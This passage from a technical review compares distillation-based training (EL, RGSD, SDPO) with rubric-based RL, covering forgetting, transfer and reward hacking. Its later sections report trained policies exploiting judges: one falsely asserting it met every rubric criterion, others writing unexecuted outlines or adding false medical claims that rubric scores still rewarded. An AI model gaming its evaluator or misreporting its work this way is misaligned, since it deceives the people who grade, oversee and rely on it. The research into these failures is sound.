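On new RubricHub prompts in medicine, RGSD gained an average of 8.8 points and GRPO gained 7.1. On HealthBench, RGSD kept only 38 per cent of its gain, while GRPO kept 68 per cent. Nearly all of GRPO's advantage comes from two of the four models, each trained once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. GRPO's responses were also 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as RGSD's on the Qwen2.5 models, which may have helped them meet more of HealthBench's criteria.

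Distillation alone did worse in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. It lowered the HealthBench score of Qwen3-1.7B by 3.1 points and that of Qwen3-4B by 4.7, while GRPO raised them by 2.0 and 5.7. On ResearchQA, distillation gained 1.8 and 1.0 points, compared with 7.6 and 11.3 for GRPO. Distillation also raised scores on LLMEval-Med, a clinical benchmark, by 1.6 and 3.0 points, so it didn't harm medical ability in general. GRPO raised them by 2.2 and 4.8.

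Training with the same kind of teacher carried over well to other tasks when it also used a reward. RELAY, which combines the two and later removes the teacher, raised HealthBench scores by 7.4 and 8.8 points and ResearchQA scores by 16.2 and 13.9, all larger gains than GRPO's. A rubric-reading teacher can therefore contribute to transfer, although training only to match it worked poorly.

### Forgetting

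A model can also lose abilities that training did not target. Ye and colleagues measured this with IFEval, the test of following precise instructions. The table adds RL to the earlier comparison of fixed and updated teachers, for Qwen3-8B trained on its own feedback:

| Training | WildChat score | IFEval accuracy | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 83.5 | |
| RL | 79.2 | 81.3 | −2.2 |
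| EL, fixed teacher | 80.0 | 83.1 | −0.4 |
| EL, teacher updated each epoch | 80.7 | 74.9 | −8.6 |
| The same, with general prompts mixed in | 80.7 | 79.9 | −3.6 |

Even with the general prompts, the version with an updated teacher forgot more than RL did, and it scored only 0.7 points higher on WildChat than the version with a fixed teacher.

The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites *RL's Razor*, which found that forgetting grows with the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task. RL on a model's own responses tends to move the model relatively little. The review therefore conjectures that dense self-distillation, which constrains every token, causes more forgetting than RL with one reward per response, but less than training on fixed texts.

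The evidence for this order conflicts. According to the review, *Denser ≠ Better* found that self-distillation forgot more than RL when a model learned a series of tasks, whereas Hübotter and colleagues found that their self-distillation method, SDPO, forgot less than GRPO. The two versions of EL, one with a fixed teacher and one with an updated teacher, fall on either side of RL, although their supervision was equally dense. They differed in how far the student's target could move from the initial model, so that distance explains these results better than density does.

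### When the teacher knows the answer

A teacher with privileged context can behave in ways that make sense only with that context. In the review's robotics example, one driving agent knows the exact layout of the road, and a second agent, which has only a camera, learns to imitate it. This works because the camera shows what the first agent knew. If the student cannot recover the teacher's information, imitation can produce poor behavior, which is known as the imitation gap.

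In mathematics, a teacher that has read the solution has little reason to write "wait" or "let me check", but a student without the solution may need to. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by counting ten words that often mark uncertainty, including "maybe", "hmm" and "check", in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model's responses to 100 difficult problems.

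| What the model reads besides the problem | Problems solved | Average tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution in view. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, fell from 54.8 to 20.2 per cent. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers the model had written without help left it at 51.0 per cent. Both sets of answers were correct, so the larger drop came from how the answers reached the result. The answers written with the solution in view expressed less doubt and were also shorter, at about 2,000 tokens against 12,000, and this test doesn't separate the effects of those two differences.

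On-policy training reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With a fixed teacher that was given full solutions, SDPO lowered accuracy by about 40 per cent on AIME 2024 and 15 per cent on AMC 2023, another competition. GRPO raised accuracy slightly on both, from 54.7 to 56.0 on AIME and from 89.3 to 91.1 on AMC. In a run with Qwen3-8B, where the teacher was given solutions without their reasoning traces, the student matched GRPO on the training problems, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling.

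Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during GRPO to test whether the loss of expressed doubt causes the decline. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. The same group's *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned four models on their own reasoning with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. All four did worse on AIME 2024, and the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 50 to 30 per cent. Two of the other drops were only two problems each, so the evidence comes mainly from the DeepSeek result.

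Updating the teacher made the decline worse, just as it made forgetting worse in EL. In Kim's experiments, even a teacher that moved only 5 per cent of the way towards the student at each update led to shorter responses and lower accuracy than a fixed teacher. The researchers describe a feedback loop in which a more confident student makes the teacher more confident, and the teacher then makes the student more confident still.

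Suppressing doubt does less harm when the test resembles the training. SDPO beat GRPO on a chemistry dataset whose 2,400 questions fall into only six types. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, with responses up to eight times shorter. But SDPO reduced the model's accuracy on new competition problems, and the drop was larger when the training set was smaller. Even after training on the full set of 14,000 problems, the model was less accurate than before training. With GRPO, accuracy on new problems improved as the training set grew.

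### Reasoning models and instruct models

The policies in the main EL experiments did not write long reasoning traces, because Qwen3-8B ran with its thinking mode off and the OLMo model was the Instruct version. This matters because *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that self-distillation with solutions harms reasoning models more reliably than instruct models. Five reasoning models were trained on maths problems and tested on three competitions, with sixteen answers to each problem. Average accuracy fell for all five, with the largest drop from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and the smallest 0.8 points for the OLMo reasoning model.

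The same kind of training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, raised the average accuracy of two instruct models by 0.6 points each. Of two comparable reasoning models, one lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6, so the contrast between instruct and reasoning models is only a tendency. In a clearer test, self-distillation on responses with reasoning traces lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 59.1 to 53.2 per cent, while self-distillation on responses without them left it at 59.0. The model used its thinking mode in both final tests.

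Training responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, while the tests allowed nearly ten times as many. The short limit might have taught the models to stop thinking early, but a control with a larger teacher suggests that it wasn't the main cause. Under the same limit, learning from Qwen3-8B raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent when the teacher wasn't given the solutions, but lowered it to 35.0 per cent when the teacher was given them.

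Kaur and colleagues also looked for points in a response where every possible next token had a probability below 25 per cent, so the reasoning could go several ways. Giving the teacher the full solution cut the median share of such points from 8.3 to 3.5 per cent in a reasoning model's responses, but the share stayed near 6 per cent in an instruct model's. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than the full solution.

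General advice should carry less of this risk than a solution because it doesn't give the answer. For example, a writer told to "state limitations before capabilities" still has to work out what the limitations are. The maths results therefore don't imply that EL would harm a reasoning model, but the EL experiments don't rule it out. RGSD successfully trained two reasoning models, with their reasoning traces excluded from the loss.

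### When the teacher thinks differently

Distillation can also fail when the teacher has no special information. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small DeepSeek reasoning model on maths with two different teachers. Using a version of the same small model after further RL closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between student and teacher. Using a larger and slightly stronger model from the same family produced no improvement. The share of likely next tokens common to student and teacher rose from 72 to 91 per cent in successful runs but hardly changed in failed ones.

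Zheng's rubric-reading teacher looks more like the failed case. The overlap between its 64 most likely tokens and the student's rose only from 40 to 44 per cent during distillation. Li and colleagues used shorter lists of tokens, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a long rubric may change the teacher's predictions so much that they no longer resemble the student's, even though both models started with the same weights. A few lines of advice would probably change the predictions less.

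Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment, using the small model after RL as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what RL had taught it. The same happened when the larger DeepSeek model was the teacher, even though it scored slightly higher than the student. Distillation thus moves a student towards the teacher's habits whether or not they are better. EL uses this effect in its general prompts, which bring the student back to the initial model's habits on ordinary requests, while the advice continues to change the student's habits on WildChat prompts.

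Long responses are another difficulty. When Li's teacher took over a student's solution after 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 points higher than when the student continued alone, but the gain was only 2 points after 16,000 tokens. Training worked best with responses of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000. EL's limit of 4,096 tokens is within the range that worked, at least for maths.

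### Density, closeness or general advice

Dense supervision cannot be the main reason EL transfers well. The rubric-reading teachers and the solution-reading teachers also supplied a target for every token, yet some of their students ended up worse than they began.

The best-supported explanation for why models keep old abilities is that they stay close to the initial model, since EL caused little forgetting with a fixed teacher and a lot with an updated one. Closeness does not explain improvement on new tasks, because an unchanged model would be the closest and would not improve. Starting the teacher from the initial weights does not guarantee closeness either. In Ye's comparison of four texts, the teachers given a critique or a rubric lowered IFEval accuracy, while the teacher given general advice did not.

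That comparison makes general advice the most plausible explanation for EL's advantage on new tasks, but it covered only held-out WildChat prompts and IFEval. The two explanations may also be hard to separate, because advice that changes the teacher's predictions only slightly keeps the student close to its initial state.

None of these studies separates the effect of the advice's content from the effect of changing the model less. A direct test would train separate copies of one model on general advice, on the rubric, on advice about unrelated prompts, and with RL. It would then use WildBench, HealthBench and IFEval to compare checkpoints that had moved equally far from the initial model. If the copy trained on relevant advice still scored higher, the content of the advice would be responsible. If its lead disappeared, EL's main benefit would be that it changes the model less.

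## Does replacing the score with guidance reduce reward hacking?

Ye and colleagues claim that EL mitigates reward hacking. Their main evidence is that RL improved more than EL on training prompts but less on other tests, a pattern that overfitting could also produce. Rezaei and colleagues have more direct evidence from RGSD because they counted the false claims each policy made. But RGSD gives the student no feedback on its responses, so its results are limited evidence about the benefits of written advice.

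### Gains on old and new prompts

Ye and colleagues tested the trained policies on 1,000 of the 7,500 training prompts and compared the improvement there with the improvement on the held-out prompts, AlpacaEval and WildBench. With Qwen3-8B as the policy and its initial version giving the feedback, RL improved more than EL on the training prompts but less on the other three tests. On the held-out prompts, RL gained 1.1 points and EL gained 1.9. They report a similar pattern with GPT-4o's feedback, except that RL beat EL on AlpacaEval.

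They suggest that a score carries so little information that the policy can drift towards patterns that raise the training reward without helping elsewhere. Whether this is hacking depends on what RL learned from the training prompts. Each explanation predicts different changes in the scores:

| What the policy learned | Training judge, old prompts | Training judge, new prompts | Independent judge, old prompts | Independent judge, new prompts |
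|---|---|---|---|---|
| To write better | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| To answer the training prompts | Up | Flat | Up | Flat |
| To please the judge | Up | Up | Flat or down | Flat or down |

A policy that has learned that a judge rewards self-praise can praise itself in response to any prompt, so its scores should rise on new prompts too. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the exploitation rate rose on test prompts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma-3-12B judged its own answers to maths problems without a reference solution. In three of five runs, its approval rate on 256 held-out problems rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share of correct answers did not change significantly. By the end of those runs it accepted 75 to 82 per cent of wrong answers, up from 54 per cent. The other two runs showed no such inflation.

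The choice of evaluator also suggests overfitting. GPT-4o scored the held-out prompts and presumably the training prompts. If so, RL's larger gain on the training prompts persisted when GPT-4o replaced Qwen3-8B as the judge, as it would if the policy had really learned to answer those prompts better. However, GPT-4o also wrote the rubrics, so it is not a fully independent judge.

The RL policy received 24 scores for each training prompt, so it might have learned exploits specific to one prompt, such as a sentence that earned undeserved credit only under that prompt's rubric. Such an exploit would produce a gap between training prompts and new ones, but so would overfitting, and only an independent check of the responses could distinguish the two.

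There may also have been little hacking for EL to reduce. RL scored above the initial model in 15 of its 16 results on the other benchmarks, and on the held-out prompts in all four settings. Ye's runs were also short, at about 88 updates, whereas the HealthBench score of Mahmoud's weakly judged policy began to fall only after step 200. The difference in training data is smaller. At about 130 prompts per step, Mahmoud's policy had trained on about 26,000 prompts by its peak, counting repeats, compared with 22,500 in Ye's entire run.

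### Can lost information cause hacking?

Ye and colleagues claim only that EL reduces the hacking caused by compressing the judge's assessment into a score, not that it corrects a biased judge.

Compression can cause hacking in principle, even if the judge's opinion is always right. Suppose the judge rounds its exact opinion to the nearest integer. One policy always writes responses worth 7.4, which score 7. Half of a second policy's responses are worth 6.6, which also score 7, and half are worth 7.6, which score 8. RL would favor the second policy because its average score is higher, 7.5 against 7.0, even though its average quality is lower, 7.1 against 7.4.

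Rounding changes a score by at most half a point, so it can distort the difference between two policies by at most one point out of 10. The gains in Ye's experiments were much smaller than that, so rounding could have affected them, but the paper does not measure whether it did. Rounding also can't explain why a judge credits a response for content it lacks, the kind of error Mahmoud and colleagues found their policies exploiting.

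### Checks that could detect exploitation

Ye and colleagues cross-checked their main conclusions with only one stronger evaluator. Judges from several other model families could score the same responses against the same rubrics. Their scores would show how much of each method's gain depends on the feedback model's preferences.

Part of this check is easy in EL, because the coach already scores every response, though the training program discards the scores. If the coach's scores rose during training while the panel's stayed flat, the policy would be learning from the coach's advice how to get higher scores from the coach. The runs that use the policy's own initial version as the feedback model seem the best ones to check first, since *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a trend within a model family for hacking to develop faster against weaker judges.

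Yang and colleagues used a two-judge version of this check to test rubric dropout. They looked for a growing gap between the judges' scores, because a judge that is always equally generous only adds a constant to the gap. They also tracked the full-rubric reward on the training task to check that dropout was not reducing hacking merely by slowing training. The same control matters for EL because it improved less than RL on its training prompts.

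Judges without the rubric could find faults that both the rubric and the coach overlook. AlpacaEval provides this check to some extent, though Ye's win rates may partly reflect response length. Human raters would be a further safeguard, because policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments learned to fool the reference judge as well as the training judge, so agreement between two models may not be enough.

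A fair comparison also requires policies that have moved equally far from the initial model. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve for RL, the gain in true quality at a distance *d* from the initial model is *d*(α − β log *d*). If α is 1 and β is 0.3 (invented values), the gain is 2.6 at a distance of 5, peaks at 3.1 near 10, and falls to 2.0 at 20. A policy that stopped at 5 would look less hacked than one that continued to 20, even if both had trained in the same way against the same reward. EL with a fixed teacher may simply have stopped earlier on such a curve. Ye and colleagues don't report these distances.

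### Length and false claims

The RGSD evidence is more directly relevant to exploitation because it concerns the content of the responses. Rezaei and colleagues compared RGSD with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as GRPO's judge, and matched the two on prompts, initial model, learning rate and number of updates. On the two Qwen2.5 models, responses from GRPO's best checkpoints were 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as those from RGSD's, and responses from its final checkpoints were 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. The longer responses did not score consistently higher on the rubrics.

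To find out what the longer responses contained, the team audited the medical run with Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5.4 extracted every checkable claim from the answers to 300 HealthBench prompts. In a second call, it labelled each claim correct, incorrect or fabricated, relying on its own medical knowledge without a web search. The table combines the last two labels as false:

| Training step | GRPO: claims per response | GRPO: false | RGSD: claims per response | RGSD: false |
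|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 | 30.5% | 16.1 | 30.6% |
| 100 | 29.2 | 40.1% | 25.6 | 34.5% |
| 200 | 33.5 | 42.7% | 25.8 | 37.5% |
| 300 | 40.0 | 43.8% | 24.8 | 35.6% |
| 400 | 39.6 | 44.7% | 27.8 | 37.7% |
| 450 | 38.4 | 45.1% | 25.8 | 35.1% |

The two methods started from the same model and the same responses, so the small differences at step 0 come from the auditor. By step 450, GRPO had added about 10 correct claims and 12.5 false ones to the average response, while RGSD had added about 5.6 correct claims and 4.1 false ones. So 55 per cent of the claims added under GRPO were false, compared with 42 per cent under RGSD.

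Some of the difference in accuracy comes from how many claims each policy made. At step 100, GRPO made 29.2 claims per response, of which 40.1 per cent were false. At step 400, RGSD made 27.8, of which 37.7 per cent were false. The gap at these similar claim counts was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 10 at the end of training. This is a single pair of checkpoints, but it suggests that RGSD was more accurate largely because it stopped adding claims sooner.

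About two thirds of the increase in GRPO's false share came in the first 100 steps, while the HealthBench score in Mahmoud's similar run was still rising. At the checkpoints that Rezaei and colleagues chose for their main comparison, GRPO had the higher HealthBench score, 32.9 against 30.1. GPT-5.4 both awarded those scores, using rubrics, and found the false claims in the audit. Responses can therefore score better on rubrics while being less accurate, even when the same model assesses both.

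The audit has several limits. GPT-5.4 may be wrong about medical facts, and its "incorrect" label includes claims that are oversimplified or lack an important caveat, which may partly explain why nearly a third of the untrained model's claims counted as false. The team audited only one training run of each method, and the GRPO run used a weak judge. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the GRPO-trained model still wrote about 1,200 tokens per medical response at the end of training, compared with about 700 for the RGSD-trained model, but the team did not audit those responses.

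Response lengths followed a different pattern for the Qwen3 reasoning models. In medicine, both methods made responses a few hundred tokens longer. In science, GRPO made responses shorter than the initial model's, while RGSD made them somewhat longer. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the effect on length depends on the model family.

The paper did not test directly whether the longer responses had exploited GPT-4o-mini. One way to test this would be to have both GPT-4o-mini and a panel of stronger judges grade responses from GRPO and RGSD, even though RGSD does not train on GPT-4o-mini's scores. If GPT-4o-mini overrated GRPO's responses much more than RGSD's, relative to the panel, that would be clear evidence that RGSD exploits it less.

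### Distillation before RL

In EL's follow-up, Chen and colleagues trained their coaches on tasks with no judge to exploit, so it does not supply the missing checks. The closest later test is *OPD Before RL*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University. They trained students first by distillation from a larger teacher that was given the rubric, then by rubric-based RL with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

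They compared this with RL alone, distillation alone, and RL after ordinary imitation, in which the student first copies finished answers that the teacher wrote with the rubric in view. GPT-4o-mini then graded the responses to new prompts. For criteria about content, it had to quote supporting text, and its instructions ruled out credit for merely claiming to meet a criterion. A script checked the quotations. The table gives the scores in per cent:

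| Policy and test | RL alone | Distillation alone | Imitation, then RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench | 56.7 | 49.5 | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ResearchQA | 66.7 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RubricHub science | 62.0 | 64.2 | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench | 58.3 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ResearchQA | 67.2 | 61.4 | 72.1 | 79.7 |
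| Qwen2.5-7B, RubricHub science | 65.1 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 82.9 |

The training judge, Qwen3-32B, scored distillation alone below RL alone on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini scored distillation alone higher in science, by 2.2 points for the smaller model and 5.4 for the larger, but scored RL alone higher or about the same on the other two benchmarks. The reversal in science could mean that part of RL's lead came from learning what Qwen3-32B scores highly rather than from better answers. But the two judges also had different instructions, and GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge in Mahmoud's study, so the reversal is only modest evidence of hacking.

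The clearest hacking occurred when RL followed imitation. One science task asks for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability that a physical system is in each of its states. The policy replied that it had presented every step, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric's criteria. Qwen3-32B gave this reply full marks. The policy trained first by distillation supplied actual formulas and scored 0.65.

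After 600 steps of RL, a keyword search flagged such language in 75.2 per cent of responses from the policy trained by imitation and 1.7 per cent of those from the distilled policy. Wang and colleagues then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged responses with instructions to quote evidence and ignore unsupported claims. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40 for the policy trained by imitation and from 0.894 to 0.889 for the distilled policy.

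The policy may have learned the exploit from the imitation data, because the teacher was told to maximise the rubric score. In another run the teacher had no such instruction, and the policy found a different exploit. It wrote outlines telling the reader to "provide a quantitative example" or discuss a point, without doing so itself. One such outline, on why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, scored 30 out of 30. The distilled policy rarely wrote such outlines either.

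These results show that what a policy learns before RL can affect how it later exploits a judge. They do not establish whether distillation reduces hacking relative to RL alone, because the hacking analysis compared only the two policies that had a training stage before RL. The keyword searches also targeted exploits that researchers had seen in the imitation runs, so they could have missed a different exploit used by the distilled policy. In the final comparison on new science prompts, the 7B policies scored 81.5 and 82.9 per cent, a much smaller gap than the second grading by Qwen3-32B would suggest. That comparison may have used checkpoints with less hacking, or GPT-4o-mini may have missed some unsupported claims.

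### Three possible causes

If guidance does reduce hacking, the cause could be richer information about each response, the absence of a judge's score, or a target that limits how far the policy can move. The methods combine these features differently:

| Method | Feedback on each response | Judge or coach during training | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-based RL | A score | Judge | As high a score as possible |
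| RGSD | None | Neither | Frozen teacher with the rubric |
| EL, fixed teacher | Written advice | Coach | Frozen teacher with advice |
| EL, updated teacher | Written advice | Coach | Teacher updated each epoch |

Richer assessment cannot explain RGSD's lower rate of false claims, because no model assesses the student's responses during training. Unlike GRPO, RGSD has no judge and uses a frozen target, so its results can't separate the effects of these two differences.

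The absence of a judge explains less in EL, because the coach's mistakes can still affect its advice. A coach that favors self-praise might advise the policy to emphasize how thorough its answers are. Even removing the judge altogether doesn't guarantee a reliable signal, since *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher can favor pathological responses.

A limited target could explain both EL's smaller gain on training prompts and RGSD's slower growth in claims. RGSD trains the student to write what the initial model would write if it could see the rubric, and nothing rewards the student for adding more claims. GRPO also had a penalty for moving away from the initial model, but that penalty was evidently too weak to stop responses from getting longer. *OPD Before RL* complicates this explanation, because its distilled policy showed few signs of hacking even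 after 600 steps of RL without the teacher. Distillation may also help by improving the policy's behavior before RL begins.

Ye and colleagues have already trained policies that could help separate these causes. Their comparison of teacher prompts included a coach limited to nine directives and a teacher that read only the rubric, but they don't report these policies' gains on training prompts or independent judges' verdicts. If these policies improved in quality about as much as the one trained on full advice and exploited the feedback model as little, richer information would not be the main cause. An RL run with a penalty that kept the policy equally close to the initial model would then test whether staying close is enough on its own to limit exploitation.

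## Can the teacher's signal be exploited too?

Ye and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect less hacking from EL. They argue that RL trains a model toward the responses with the highest reward and so exploits any feature that raises the score, whereas distillation only trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, which gives it no incentive to go further than the teacher. A short derivation supports part of this argument but also shows that distillation has a hidden reward.

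### The reward hidden in distillation

Let p be the student's probability for a response, q the teacher's and b the initial model's. Distillation reduces the average of log(p/q) over the student's responses. Dividing p and q by b leaves their ratio unchanged, so log(p/q) = log(p/b) − log(q/b). Averaging this and reversing the sign gives

−KL(p ‖ q) = E[log(q/b)] − KL(p ‖ b)

Minimising the reverse KL to the teacher is therefore the same as maximising the right-hand side, which has the form of RL with a KL penalty and a hidden reward of log(q/b). In EL with a fixed teacher, q comes from the model with the coach's advice and b from the same model without it, so the reward measures how much more likely the advice makes a response. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this equivalence in *Learning beyond Teacher* and point out that b can be any model, because it cancels out.

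*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows that the same identity holds at a single position. For the disclaimer's next word, the student initially gave "for", "not" and "intended" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the advised teacher gave them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The word "for" has a hidden reward of −0.69, "not" has 0.69 and "intended" has zero.

| What the student does | Average hidden reward | Distance from the initial model | Reward minus distance |
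|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as it was | −0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Matches the teacher | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Always writes "not" | 0.69 | 1.20 | −0.51 |

Without a penalty, RL would teach the model to always write "not", because that earns the most reward. With the penalty, doing so is worse than not training at all and matching the teacher is best, so Ye and colleagues are right to that extent.

Their contrast is overstated, though, because RL with a KL penalty also has a target distribution, as in the toy experiment. For a reward r and a penalty of strength β, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives this distribution as b · exp(r/β), rescaled to add up to 1. With the hidden reward and a β of 1, the formula gives exactly the teacher's probabilities. With a β of 0.5, the probability of "not" rises from 0.6 to 0.83, and with a β of 0.1 it exceeds 0.999. How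 strongly a method optimizes for reward therefore depends on the weight of the penalty, which is fixed at 1 in distillation and chosen by the developer in RL.

In distillation, developers can also give the hidden reward more weight than the penalty. When Yang, Liu and colleagues did this, students improved further in maths and code and sometimes outperformed their teachers. If a teacher's shift away from the initial model were a mistake, the extra weight would exaggerate it.

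### A coach with a fixed preference

The best student is a copy of the advised teacher, so any flaw that the advice introduces into the teacher becomes part of what the student is trained to match. EL therefore cannot correct a biased feedback model, as Ye and colleagues concede.

As a made-up example, suppose a student has a 50 per cent chance of adding another paragraph after each paragraph of a disclaimer, so its disclaimers average two paragraphs. The coach favours long answers and advises thoroughness after every response, however long. With this advice in its prompt, the teacher has a 75 per cent chance of adding another paragraph each time, so its disclaimers average four. A student that learns to match the teacher also averages four, and the same advice then has no further effect.

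The hidden reward in this example is a length bonus of log(0.75/0.5), or 0.41, for each additional paragraph. If a judge gave the same bonus, RL with β = 1 would lead to the same average of four paragraphs. With β = 0.5, the bonus would outweigh the penalty for every additional paragraph, and responses would end only at the length limit. EL limits the damage here because its weight and teacher are fixed, not because its feedback is written.

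The limit disappears if the student becomes the teacher for the next epoch. In the example, the advice triples the odds of continuing, from 1:1 to 3:1. If the advice triples the odds in each epoch and the student matches its teacher every time, the average disclaimer has 4 paragraphs after the first epoch, 10 after the second and 28 after the third.

A coach with a constant bias does more harm than one that makes inconsistent mistakes, because calls for thoroughness and for brevity can cancel each other out, as the conflicting advice about openings did. A constant bias is also easy to mistake for good coaching, since "be thorough" is as general and reusable as EL's instructions require.

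EL does make such a bias easier to find. A developer can read the advice before training on it and count how often the coach asks for more detail and how often for less. A developer can also read a judge's written analysis, but the policy doesn't learn from it.

Written feedback can also lead to reward hacking without any training. In iterative self-refinement, a model repeatedly revises a text using an evaluator's comments and ratings. When the same language model edits and evaluates an essay, its ratings can rise while human readers find the essay no better or even worse. How severe this is depends on the model's size and how much context the two roles share. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader version, in which a deployed model causes harmful side effects while pursuing a goal through repeated interaction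 with the world. For example, an agent trying to raise engagement on Twitter may reread its earlier tweets and adapt the next ones.

These are precedents for EL more than evidence about it, because they don't update the models' weights. The essay evaluator also gave ratings, so the text may not have caused the problem by itself. EL's coach reads each response separately and shares no running conversation with the student, which removes one of the two risk factors. But in half of the main EL runs, the coach was the student's initial version, so the two probably had many of the same blind spots.

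### Where the loss departs from the derivation

The derivation applies to whole responses, but EL's loss is computed token by token. A token affects the whole-response divergence both at its own position and through the text that follows from it. The usual token-level loss counts only the first effect, as Yang, Liu and colleagues note. Suppose the student and the teacher assign the same probability to opening a disclaimer with a list, but very different probabilities to what comes next once a list has begun. The whole-response objective would make lists rarer. The token-level loss would not change how often lists appear, only the text inside them.

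EL also divides the loss by the length of the response, so a correction in a 2,000-token response counts a tenth as much as the same correction in a 200-token one. The loss includes only the student's 256 most likely tokens and doesn't rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, so the student can lower it slightly by shifting probability to other tokens. This should matter little as long as the 256 tokens hold nearly all the probability.

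More importantly, the derivation assumes that the teacher stays the same whatever the student writes, but EL gives the teacher advice that depends on the student's response. If a disclaimer has many headings and the coach praises its clear structure, the teacher will assign the headings a higher probability, and training will reinforce them whether or not they help a reader.

### A student far worse than its teacher

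If distillation only matched the teacher, the student should never end up much worse than both the teacher and its own starting point. Cui, Yan and colleagues, in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found a case in which most of its responses did. They treat the teacher as a hidden reward model and compare two pairs of models trained on maths. In the successful pair, the teacher is a version of the student after further RL. In the other, which Li and colleagues had already reported as a failure, Qwen3-4B teaches Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without post-training. The table gives results on three years of AIME, the maths competition:

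| Model | Correct | Reached the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful pair: teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Successful pair: student before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Successful pair: student after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Failed pair: teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Failed pair: student before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Failed pair: student after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

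The failed student solved a few more problems than before, but nearly all its answers reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens. The training loss did not reveal the failure, because it fell as smoothly as in the successful pair.

The teacher favoured different kinds of responses in the successful and failed pairs. Before training, the researchers ranked the student's responses by how much higher the teacher's probabilities were than the student's. The highest-ranked responses were shorter and more often correct in the successful pair, but long, repetitive and almost never correct in the failed pair. Replacing the teacher with Qwen3-8B or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B led to a similar pattern.

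A teacher can favour text that it would rarely write because it only predicts the next token of whatever text it is given. Once a sentence has appeared three times in a row, most language models predict a fourth, including models that would almost never start such a loop. Suppose that on ordinary text the teacher's log probability is on average 0.2 below the student's. After 200 such tokens, the student starts a loop with a token to which it gives a probability of 0.01 and the teacher gives 0.001, a difference of −2.3. For the next 1,800 tokens, both models predict the repetition with near certainty and the difference is about zero. The average over the whole response is −0.02, so by this measure the loop looks ten times better than ordinary text. (The numbers are again invented.)

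Training discourages the token that started the loop, but only weakly. Cui and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, average the loss over the response, which divides the correction of −2.3 by about 2,000. This makes it roughly as weak as the correction to an ordinary token in a 200-token response. The averaging explains why loops go uncorrected better than it explains why they spread. They can spread only if the teacher favours some step that leads into them, perhaps by giving the token that ends the response a lower probability than the student does. The rankings compare whole responses, so they don't identify that step.

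Cui and colleagues then kept the same teacher but excluded every response that reached the length limit from the loss. The student recovered from the loops, and its average accuracy on four competition tests rose from 10.2 to 13.2 per cent, although only about a tenth of the responses still contributed to training. With the two larger teachers, the same change added 0.5 and 2.6 points. Starting from a fine-tuned student, which rarely produced such loops, also avoided the problem.

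Even in successful runs, distillation mostly made existing behaviour more frequent. No trained student could solve an AIME problem that the initial student could not solve in up to 1,024 attempts. This comparison favours the initial student, because only it got extra attempts. Still, the result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that, with biased judges, a policy could exploit only features that already appeared in its responses. The failed student's loops were also present at the start, in 4.2 per cent of its answers.

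These experiments used a separate teacher on maths problems, with no written feedback, and the student that failed could solve almost nothing at first. EL's default teacher starts as a copy of a student that has already learned to follow instructions, so the two should disagree less about unusual text. The result still refutes the general claim that distillation keeps a student close to its teacher's behaviour. It also means that reading the advised teacher's own answers isn't enough. A developer would also need to see which of the student's responses the teacher favours, including the worst ones.

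### Teacher hacking

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the truth that the teacher approximates. They call this teacher hacking. It differs from overfitting because the student still matches the teacher on new prompts.

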